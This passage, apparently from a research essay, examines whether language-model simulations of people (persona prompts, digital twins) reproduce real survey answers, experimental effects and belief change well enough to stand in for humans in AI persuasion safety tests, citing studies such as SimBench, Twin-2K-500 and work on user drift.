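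Explanatory models also extrapolate badly when the explanation is wrong. Suppose that people follow Grether's rule in the example above, but a tester has chosen affine distortion because it fits the weaker evidence equally well. The tester will conclude that no single message can push the target past 0.65, when a strong enough one would reach 0.81 or more. An equation gives a definite answer for evidence of any strength, even where nobody has data. This can make it more misleading than a black box, which doesn't come with an explanation of why its answers should be right.

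The advantage of an explicit rule is that testers can inspect its assumptions. For example, affine distortion implies a ceiling, so a tester can design an experiment to look for one. The experiment could avoid harm by using overwhelming evidence for a claim that is true and unimportant, and a dozen or so participants might be enough to reject one of the rules. The result might not hold for topics people feel strongly about, where motivated updating predicts the most resistance, so the tester would need to repeat the experiment on at least one such topic.

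Until someone has done that, it is reasonable to simulate every rule that fits the existing data and report the whole range. In the example, the range is 0.51 to 0.81 for evidence a hundred times more likely. To show that a risk is below a threshold, the tester would use 0.81. The true value could still be higher, because people may follow a rule that nobody has thought to include.

The tester also can't save effort by simulating only the most gullible kind of person. Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem by the economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang about persuaders who commit in advance to how they will reveal evidence. Under this theorem, if two different rules each distort Bayesian beliefs in a consistent and reversible way, neither is easier to exploit in every situation. For example, a target who over-reacts to evidence is easy to convince when the evidence is favourable, but is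 also easily lost when it isn't. The simulated person who gives the most cautious test therefore depends on the persuader and its goal, so the tester has to work out whom to simulate in each new case.

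## Do simulated people give the answers real people give?

A simulated person needs realistic opinions before a persuasion test begins. If real people initially give a claim a probability of 0.3 and simulated people give it 0.6, even a perfect rule for changing beliefs will produce the wrong result. Researchers can check for this by asking both groups the same questions and comparing the answers. They do this in several ways, and a simulation can pass one check while failing another badly.

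### Four measures of agreement

Suppose 100 people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they would trust an unexpected call from their bank, and 20 choose each number. Suppose also that 100 simulated people all choose 3.

The simplest check compares the average answers of real and simulated people. If both groups average 3 on a question, the simulation looks perfect. When the averages differ, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation of the human answers so they can compare gaps across questions with different scales.

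A stricter check compares whole distributions, meaning how many people give each answer. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with steps of 1, it is

*W* = Σ |*F*<sub>h</sub>(*k*) − *F*<sub>s</sub>(*k*)|,

where *F*<sub>h</sub>(*k*) and *F*<sub>s</sub>(*k*) are the shares of human and simulated answers at or below *k*. In the bank example, the 40 people who chose 1 or 5 are two steps from the simulated answer and the 40 who chose 2 or 4 are one step away, so *W* is (40 × 2 + 40 × 1)/100, or 1.2 steps. That is a large error on a scale only four steps long.

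Measuring correlation across individuals requires digital twins, because each simulated person needs a real counterpart. For each question, the researcher checks whether people who gave higher answers than others have twins who also did. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average and the distribution unchanged, but would destroy the match between each person and their twin.

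Normalised accuracy allows for the fact that people are inconsistent. Researchers ask the participants the same questions again some weeks later and calculate

normalised accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers).

A score of 1 means that the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

Most researchers run only the easier checks. Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that used simulated answers in empirical research. In 35 of them the researchers checked only averages, in 11 they checked distributions, and in 6 they compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions.

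Another popular test asks human raters to tell simulated answers from real ones. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues showed evaluators short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The evaluators were about as likely to call GPT-3's lists human as the real ones. Such a result shows that single answers are plausible, which is useful if the persuader might behave differently with an obviously artificial target. But a rater who sees one answer at a time can't know how many people would give it. The hundred simulated people who all choose 3 would pass because 3 is an ordinary answer, and a set of shuffled twins would pass too.

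### Two sets of twins

The best-known digital twins are built from interviews. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. They built a twin from each transcript and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which measures social attitudes. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The twins' normalised accuracy, which divides their accuracy by the participants' own consistency, was 85%. Twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure.

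Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used questionnaires instead. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and built a simulated twin of each person from most of the answers. They held back 88 questions, from classic experiments on judgement and a pricing study, to test the twins. For answers on a numerical scale, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a share of the scale's range. The twins scored 71.72% and the participants' own repeated answers scored 81.72%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 88%.

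This 88% is less impressive than it sounds because random guessing scored 59.17% on the same questions, or 72% when divided by the participants' consistency. Guessing scores this high because a random answer on a short scale is often fairly close. The twins covered about 56% of the distance between guessing and the participants' own consistency. By the same calculation, the interview agents covered about 77%, because guessing would have scored only 27% on the General Social Survey questions.

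### Nineteen new studies

Much of the Twin-2K-500 team then ran a harder test on the same participants. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers used many new questions and materials, which reduces the chance that the results were already in the language model's training data. They also varied how much information they gave the model about each person.

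| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved the twins' accuracy. They improved the correlation, but at 0.197 it is still about as weak as the correlation between height and intelligence, and the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from surveying only about ten people. Unlike the error in a small survey, the twins' error would not shrink with a larger sample.

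Newer models did not help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. Twins built on Centaur, the model trained on choices from psychology experiments, did worse than the GPT twins. This might be because Centaur is based on an older Llama model, or because of the questions' format or how much they differed from Centaur's training data. The result counts against using Centaur as a ready-made substitute for a particular person, but it is only weak evidence about how well Centaur predicts choices in laboratory tasks.

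### How accuracy can be high and correlation low

These results are compatible. Suppose people's answers to a question average 60 out of 100 and typically lie 15 points from that average. A model that answers 60 for everyone is 85% accurate. If people's answers move by 10 points when they are asked again, their consistency is 90% and the model's normalised accuracy is 94%, even though its answers contain no information about how people differ from one another.

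Ahn and colleagues tested how far this explains the published scores. In four datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the Funhouse Mirrors studies, they compared the language model's predictions with a rule that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The rule was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. It can't replace a twin, because a tester who relies on simulation wouldn't have those human averages. But the comparison shows that a twin can score well even if it captures little that is specific to its person.

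Inconsistent answers from participants don't fully explain the low correlations. Ahn and colleagues compared the answers that Twin-2K-500 participants gave to the same questions about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable, but the twins' predictions accounted for only about 5%. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, a personality score can't reveal that a generally trusting person is suspicious of banks.

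Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair is in the right order. The right order is enough for a tester to identify which people are more susceptible, but not to measure how susceptible they are.

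Interviews seem to capture individuals better than the Funhouse Mirrors results suggest. In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues gave the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 both interviews and survey answers. The resulting agents agreed with the person they simulated on 73% of the General Social Survey questions, and with an agent that had no personal information on 64%. Agents built from demographics agreed with the person on 61% and with the agent that had no personal information on 75%.

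Part of the explanation is probably that the interviews partly overlap with the survey. They contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. On five economic games with real money, for which the interviews were less informative, none of the prompted agents clearly beat a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast in Twin-2K-500, where the twins recovered far more of people's individual leanings on policy questions than on the rest. But political answers aren't reliably easier to predict, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

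A twin therefore seems to work best when it is built from material that bears directly on the question. For a test of persuasion about immigration, the tester should ask participants about immigration beforehand. For a test of scams, a long personality questionnaire may add very little. The results from the economic games suggest that even a long interview may not show how someone behaves with money.

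### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed from people's.

- The twins were too similar to each other. Their standard deviation was smaller than the human one in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average their answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of their own person.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin built from 500 answers was closer to a twin built from demographics alone than to the person.
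- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They had ideological leanings. Compared with their human counterparts, they were readier to say that people can be trusted, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.
- They were too rational and too well informed, except in some famous experiments, where the model had probably read about the mistakes people make.

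Toubia and colleagues had already found examples of the last problem. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of their twins gave the correct number. Another question was about a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine against it that kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of real people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did.

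These distortions can bias a persuasion test in opposite directions. A simulated target who trusts people too readily is too easy to persuade, while one who knows every fact is too hard to deceive. The net error could change from one topic to the next. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites work by Boelaert and colleagues in which simulated answers were strongly biased, but the direction of the bias varied unpredictably between topics. If that holds for persuasion, a tester who finds that simulated people are too gullible about vaccines can't assume they are too gullible about investments.

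### Groups as outsiders see them

Persona prompts that name a social group can also lead a model to misportray that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected free-text answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. For each identity, some participants belonged to the group and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of four language models told to speak as a member of the group.

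The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training text, in which passages that name a group are often written about its members by other people. Giving the model a typical name instead of a group label often brought its answers closer to those of Black men and women, but a difference remained.

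The models also made groups too uniform. A set of 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the researchers' five categories. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did not solve this because GPT-4's text became incoherent before its opinions were as varied as people's.

These models date from 2023, and later ones may do better. But a tester who tells a model to play a lonely pensioner may still be measuring how other people picture lonely pensioners. If those people picture someone gullible, the test could appear to confirm that pensioners are especially at risk.

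### SimBench

To see whether such problems are general, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries. The models predicted what share of a group would choose each option. The researchers scored them by total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions equal. In the bank example it is 80%. The score is

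*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)),

where *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's prediction and *U* a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally popular. The researchers average the denominator over each dataset. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose at random.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer before answering made no meaningful difference. Centaur scored 8.54. That was better than the Llama model it came from, but only about half the score of that model's ordinary instruction-tuned version (16.56), which had been further trained to follow requests.

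Models did best on opinion surveys and worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports a similar gap in a field closer to social engineering, where simulated users averaged 65.9 out of 100 on tests of attitudes and 56.1 on tests of behaviour. On questions about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), even the best models in SimBench often did worse than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to express such views. That would be a serious weakness in a test of extremist persuasion, since the people most open to it may already hold views that the model tends not to express.

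Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. Developers train assistants to find one good answer, which poorly represents a population split between several. Persuasion tests tend to use divisive questions because there is little to test where everyone agrees.

Models also did worse when Hu and colleagues asked them to predict the answers of a specific group instead of the general population. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 3 points on average. Across the models tested, the loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (about 10 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (about 1 point). The researchers chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the loss on an average question is probably smaller.

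More capable models haven't clearly solved the problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares Chiron, a model trained on human studies, with three frontier models and the ordinary model Chiron was built from. On 15 studies kept out of training, the frontier models' answers were further from the human distributions than the ordinary model's were. In one study, each frontier model gave the same answer every time within each condition. Chiron's answers were the closest, but its own developers ran the evaluation.

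### Why spread matters for risk

Spread, or how much responses vary between people, is easy to overlook when the average is right. It matters a great deal for risk because the people a persuader harms may be a small, unusually susceptible minority.

Suppose that susceptibility to a scam is normally distributed, and that people comply if they are more than two standard deviations above the average. Then 2.3% comply. Suppose also that a simulation has the right average but only 0.6 times the human standard deviation. The same threshold is then 2/0.6, or 3.33, of the simulation's standard deviations above the average, so only 0.04% of simulated people comply. Among a million users, the simulation would predict about 430 victims instead of about 23,000, or about one-fiftieth of the real number. A tester who ran a thousand simulated people would have roughly a two in three chance of seeing no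 victims.

A ratio of 0.6 is realistic for survey answers. Ahn and colleagues found median ratios of 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.99 in their four datasets. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, answers from agents built from demographics had 0.70 of the human spread, and answers from those built from interviews and surveys had 0.87. The next table applies some of these ratios to the same scam.

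| Simulated spread as a share of human spread | Simulated people who comply | Victims understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1 |
| 0.87 | 1.1% | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 11 |
| 0.60 | 0.04% | 53 |
| 0.49 | 0.002% | about 1,000 |

When most people comply, the error reverses and simulated people comply too often. If the threshold is one standard deviation below the average, 84% of real people comply, compared with 95% of simulated ones at a ratio of 0.6. Narrow spread therefore makes common responses look more common than they are and rare ones look rarer, and safety tests are usually meant to detect the rare ones.

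The simulation also distorts comparisons between persuaders, although it still ranks them correctly in this simple case. If a stronger persuader raises everyone's susceptibility by one human standard deviation, the share of real people who comply rises sevenfold, from 2.3% to 15.9%. In the simulation, the share rises more than a hundredfold, from 0.04% to 4.8%. A tester would therefore greatly overestimate the relative increase in compliance, while still underestimating how many people would comply with the stronger persuader.

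All this assumes that susceptibility is about as compressed as survey answers are, which nobody can know without testing people. Some of the human spread is also noise. If twins reproduced all the stable differences Ahn and colleagues found but none of the noise, they would have about 0.78 of the observed spread. The missing noise doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know who is always vulnerable. But a scam has to work only once, and a normally careful person may comply when tired or distracted. Other noise, such as from misread questions or careless clicks, is irrelevant to scams.

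Researchers can make simulated people's answers vary more, but the simulated people who give extreme answers may not match the real people who do. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of the simulated answers rose from 63% of the human level to 93%, according to a later analysis by Ahn and colleagues. The same fine-tuning more than halved how much of each person's particular leanings the simulations captured. Such a simulation might better estimate how many people would fall for a scam but be worse at identifying which people would.

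## Do simulated experiments find the effects real experiments find?

Simulated people could give realistic answers to every question in a survey and still react wrongly to a persuader. A persuasion test compares a treatment group with a control group, and a simulation's errors can differ between the two. Let *m*<sub>T</sub> and *m*<sub>C</sub> be the average answers of real people in the treatment and control groups, and let *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>C</sub> be the simulation's average errors in each. The simulated effect *s* is then

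*s* = (*m*<sub>T</sub> + *e*<sub>T</sub>) − (*m*<sub>C</sub> + *e*<sub>C</sub>) = *h* + (*e*<sub>T</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>),

where *h* is the real effect. As in a comparison between two persuaders, an error that is the same in both groups cancels out, but any difference between the errors becomes part of the effect. If simulated answers are only 3 points too high in the treatment group and 3 points too low in the control group, the simulated effect is 6 points too large. That is nearly half of the average effect that AI persuaders had on real people in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues.

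### How an accurate simulation gets the effect wrong

A simulation can predict most people's decisions correctly and still get the size or direction of an effect wrong. Suppose that 20% of a control group would donate to a charity, and that 30% of a treatment group would donate after hearing a sales pitch, so the real effect is 10 percentage points. A simulation predicts the right decision for 90% of the people in each group. If all its mistakes in the control group are donors it predicts will refuse, and all its mistakes in the treatment group are refusers it predicts will donate, the simulated rates are 10% and 40%, an effect of 30 points. If the mistakes run the other way, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the pitch appears to reduce donations. If the mistakes are random, with every answer having a 10% chance of being wrong, the rates are 26% and 34%, and the effect shrinks to 8 points.

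In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) showed the same problem when researchers have a language model label documents and then use the labels in a regression, for example to relate hate speech to the characteristics of the people who post it. In their demonstration on artificial data, 90% of the labels were correct, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, put the bias in that demonstration at roughly 30%. A confidence interval normally accounts only for chance variation in who ends up in the sample, so simulating more people would just narrow it around the wrong value.

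### Comparisons with past experiments

Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens by rerunning large numbers of published experiments on simulated people. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative range of Americans would, then compared its answers across the conditions of each experiment. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

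Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that *Nature* has since published the study. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised those results. But the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, though pooled expert forecasts did only about as well as the model on these.

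A model can also forecast an experiment's results without playing its participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can large language models help predict results*, using a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, against 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. This tests knowledge about people, and a model that can predict an experiment's results may still respond unrealistically as a participant.

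Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran the largest set of replications. They randomly selected 156 experiments from psychology and management journals in which participants read a scenario and responded to it. They gave the scenarios to three language models and collected as many simulated responses as each original study had participants. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the original direction. A main effect is the overall difference that one factor makes, and an interaction is a case where one factor changes the effect of another.

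| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46% | 62% | 63% |
| Non-significant human main effects that became significant | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| Difference between conditions, compared with people | 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Standard deviation, compared with people | 0.55 times | 0.48 times | 0.56 times |

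The first row is less encouraging when read alongside the third, because GPT-4 found significant effects almost everywhere, whether or not people had shown them. About 73% of all the human main effects were significant, compared with about 78% of those that were significant with GPT-4 and about 56% of the rest. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore very weak evidence that the human study had found one.

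The models seem to over-react to whatever the experimenter has changed, since the differences they produced were two and a half to nearly four times as large as in people. A simulated participant reads one short scenario with perhaps one striking detail, and a language model is very good at noticing which detail is supposed to matter. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models might instead be detecting real effects that the original studies missed, because simulated participants don't get tired or distracted. This is possible, since many psychology studies are too small to detect weak effects, but it seems less likely because reducing noise makes a difference easier to see without making it larger.

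The interactions help show who is most susceptible, because a tactic that works better on older people than on younger ones is an interaction. GPT-4 reproduced fewer than half of them. It also did much worse on some sensitive topics. It reproduced 42% of effects that involved race, compared with 77% of those that didn't, and 58% of effects that involved gender, compared with 74% of those that didn't. DeepSeek's rates dropped too, but by less, and the differences were not quite statistically significant. Claude's drops were smaller still and could easily be due to chance. The drop on sensitive topics may therefore come from how developers trained particular models, not from simulation itself.

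Cui and colleagues also excluded experiments that depended on participants' own past experiences, group interaction or repeated measurements, which account for much of what makes persuasion difficult to simulate. They had to adapt the prompts for about 35% of the studies, often because the model had ignored an important part of the scenario, but this did not significantly change the replication rates.

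Most of these experiments measured what people said, and there is less evidence on what they do. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature and were right 78% of the time. The predictions were much less reliable for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested whether the same simulated individuals gave both realistic answers and accurate effects, and found that the two systematically diverged. The associations between the models' responses were too strong. Weakening them improved the estimated effects on attitudes but not on behaviour, which suggests that the models had not captured how an intervention changes what people do.

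### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation measures whether simulated and real effects rise and fall together, but it ignores their scale. The table below shows four invented interventions, with their effects in points on a 100-point scale. The first simulation triples every real effect. The second triples them and then subtracts 4 points from each. Both have a perfect correlation of 1 with the real effects.

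| Intervention | Real people | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Personal story | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Expert's advice | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Conversation with an AI | 5 | 15 | 11 |

A tester could correctly conclude from either simulation that the AI conversation is the most persuasive intervention. From the first, the tester could also correctly conclude that every intervention works and that the personal story is twice as effective as the reminder. The second would mislead the tester on both points, because the reminder seems to backfire in it. Both simulations overestimate the effect of the AI conversation, so a developer who had decided to withhold any model with an effect above 8 points would wrongly withhold this one.

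The tester could divide the first simulation's results by three, but only if they knew three was the right number. They can't get a reliable number from past experiments, because the ratio of simulated to human effects differed between models. On the standardised scale Cui and colleagues used to compare effect sizes, GPT-4's effects averaged about 1.9 times the human ones and Claude's about 3.2 times. To find the right number for a new persuader, the tester needs results from real people.

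Simulated effects were exaggerated on average, but not in every case, so a small simulated effect doesn't guarantee that the real effect is even smaller. About one in five of GPT-4's main effects pointed in the opposite direction to the human effect, though some of these were probably effects close to zero, whose direction is largely chance. A tester who treats the exaggeration as a safety margin still has to show that it exists for the kind of persuader being tested.

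Ranking persuaders is the use of simulation that a high correlation seems to support best, but the ranking's accuracy also depends on how much the persuaders differ. If real and simulated effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.85, the simulation will put about 82% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. But Hewitt and colleagues calculated that correlation across experiments on many topics, with large effects in some and small ones in others. A developer comparing two versions of the same model is comparing effects that are much closer together. If the real effects varied only a quarter as much and the simulation's random errors stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.37, and the simulation would order only 62% of pairs correctly. This may partly explain the lower correlations in the megastudies, where the interventions usually have the same aim and often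 have similar effects.

### When simulated answers can replace human ones

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out two conditions for using a model's output in place of human measurements, and Hullman and colleagues apply them to simulated participants. First, there must be no training leakage, so that the model's accuracy on checked cases is a fair guide to its accuracy on the rest. Second, the model's errors must leave the estimated quantity unchanged. For a treatment effect, the error in the treatment group, *e*<sub>T</sub>, must equal the error in the control group, *e*<sub>C</sub>.

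Leakage is a problem because the easiest experiments to check a simulation against are the published ones, which the model is also most likely to have read. A simulation might reproduce fifty famous findings from memory and then fail on a new persuader. Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asking it to write the second half. It completed 344 of them word for word, which would be very hard to do without having seen them. When told to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still completed 330. With financial headlines, a similar instruction increased the number of exact matches from 60 to 73.

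A model that can't complete a study's text may still have learned from it, so this check is weak evidence against leakage. Another check compares accuracy on older and newer studies. In Cui and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 reproduced 75% of the main effects from before 2022 and 68% of the later ones. They found no significant difference and concluded that leakage had not systematically influenced the results. But leakage would also make accuracy lower on later studies, and the sample may have been too small to detect a difference of 7 percentage points.

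The safest check uses material that the model can't have seen. Ludwig and colleagues recommend models whose developers have published the finished parameters, because anything written after the publication date can't have been in the training data. Models available only through a company's servers are harder to check, since the company can change them without notice and may train later versions on the test material. Persuasion testers have an advantage because a persuader usually writes new messages for each conversation, but those messages can still use familiar tactics. A simulation might respond realistically to an appeal to authority, which psychologists have written about for decades, but unrealistically to a tactic that an AI system has just discovered.

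Testers can also deal with the leakage problem by choosing test cases at random from a defined set, as Manning and Horton (2025) do in *General Social Agents*. In Hullman and colleagues' description of the method, the researcher first lists every scenario of interest, for instance by combining different numbers of players and amounts of money in an economic game. The researcher then draws scenarios at random, runs them with real people and splits them into two groups, one for finding the prompts that best predict human behaviour and the other for measuring how accurate those prompts are. The model may have memorised some scenarios, but a random draw is no more likely to pick those than any others, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the whole set. The researcher can also calculate the estimate's margin of error.

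For persuasion, a tester might combine 20 topics, 5 tactics, 4 message lengths and 3 kinds of target into 1,200 scenarios. They could run 60 of these with real people, using 30 to choose a persona prompt and 30 to check it. The estimate would then apply to the other 1,140 scenarios without any assumption about what the model was trained on. It would not apply to a sixth tactic, which is a serious limitation for safety tests because the tactics that matter most may be ones nobody thought to list.

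Even a model with no leakage and high accuracy can make errors that change the estimate, as the charity example showed. Hullman and colleagues point out how difficult it is to rule out such errors. A researcher who already knew that the errors were equal in both groups would hardly need the simulation. The alternative is to measure the errors on a human sample and correct for them, but then the study still needs human participants.

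### When the treatment changes who is simulated

One reason for unequal errors is specific to language models. In a real experiment, the participant's character is fixed before the treatment begins, and random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. In a simulated experiment, the tester specifies a few facts about the person, and the model fills in the rest from everything in its prompt, including the treatment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that two simulated people with identical persona prompts can therefore become different people as soon as they receive different treatments, a problem the paper calls user drift.

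Their example is a test of two health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms, so the model might play a serious athlete, because athletes are the sort of people who have such conversations. The other coach keeps to generalities, and the model might play someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, the tester can't tell whether the coach was better or the man was easier to please. The model has learned from text in which people's characters influence what happens to them, so it treats the treatment as a clue to who the person is. Lin and colleagues conclude that a simulated experiment resembles an observational study, in which people choose their own treatment, more than it resembles a randomised trial. In their notation, the result is

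observed effect = true effect + selection bias,

where the selection bias comes from comparing different kinds of people.

This can inflate the measured effect in a persuasion test. Suppose that half of the people who fit a persona prompt are trusting and half are wary. A scammer's pitch raises the share who pay from 20% to 40% among trusting people and from zero to 20% among wary people, so the true effect is 20 points for both. Suppose also that the pitch itself makes the model play a trusting person 80% of the time, perhaps because written accounts of such pitches are usually about people who fell for them. The share who pay after the pitch is then 36% instead of 30%, and the observed effect is 26 points, with the extra 6 points coming from the larger share of trusting people. The bias could equally go the other way if an obviously suspicious message made the model play someone alert to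 fraud.

Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking simulated people about things the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call such measures negative control outcomes. If the answers differ between the treatment and control groups, the simulated populations are no longer the same. Lin and colleagues measure the difference with total variation distance, which SimBench also uses.

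Lin and colleagues tested six language models in two kinds of experiment. In the survey experiment, simulated people with a given age and sex read a statement in favour of either strict border security or more lenient enforcement, then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other kind, they talked to an AI assistant that praised or criticised a particular book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most of the models showed substantial drift. In the film experiment, the two models that the researchers expected to be weakest at inferring unstated facts showed very little. More capable models might therefore drift more, because they are better at inferring what sort of person would be in a given conversation.

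Some of the measured drift is probably not real. Total variation distance is never negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With 30 trials per condition, as most of the models had, two identical groups answering an evenly split yes-or-no question would differ by about 10% on average. With 5 trials, as Gemini 3 Flash had, they would differ by about 25%. The survey experiment's negative controls also included questions about other political priorities, such as terrorism, and a statement about national security could change a real person's answer about terrorism.

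Lin and colleagues try to reduce drift by specifying more about the simulated person, so that the model has less to fill in. After each treatment, they ask the simulated person for further details, pick one of the answers at random from either condition, and add it to the persona prompt for both. They rerun the experiment and repeat the process until the negative controls differ less between conditions. This reduced drift in all the models in the survey experiment, and it often worked in the conversations too, although GPT-OSS-20B barely improved. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which is some evidence that drift had distorted the original estimates.

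In the survey experiment, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first made drift worse in several models, while adding questions closely related to the topic reduced it. This casts doubt on the common practice of building a simulated population from census categories, but it fits the evidence that digital twins work best when they contain material on the subject of the test. For a scam test, the persona prompt should probably specify how the person handles unexpected calls, whether they have been cheated before and how much money they can spare.

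Each added detail narrows the range of people that the prompt can represent. Lin and colleagues found that the make-up of the whole simulated population sometimes changed as details were added, so a tester could end up with a fair comparison between groups that don't represent the intended population. They also didn't compare any of their corrected effects with human ones. Gemini 3 Flash's effect in the survey experiment settled at about zero, which they think is most likely due to training that makes the model stay neutral on sensitive topics. An estimate can therefore be stable without being evidence of how real people would respond.

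Persuasion testers can use the negative controls without adopting the whole procedure. After each conversation, they can ask the simulated target about facts that no persuader could alter, such as what job the person had last year or whether they have ever lost money to fraud. If the answers depend on which persuader the target met, the testers are not comparing the persuaders on the same people. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the people are the same, because the model may have changed a trait nobody asked about.

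## Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

A simulation can get the average effect right even if it changes the wrong people's minds. Suppose a message persuades mostly people who already half agreed with it, but the simulation moves firm opponents instead. The average effects may match for this message and differ for the next. A stricter check compares the change in each person's belief with the change in a simulated person who saw the same thing. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this or something close to it, and at first their results seem to conflict. Simulated people moved far more than real ones in some studies, yielded too rarely in parts of another, and ended up about right on average in one.

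### Judging single replies

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster awards a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. The researchers left out deltas that came after further discussion, so that each one recorded the effect of a single message. They then told eight language models to play the poster, showed them one reply at a time and asked whether it had changed their view.

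Simply counting how often a model agreed with the poster would be misleading, because random answers would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

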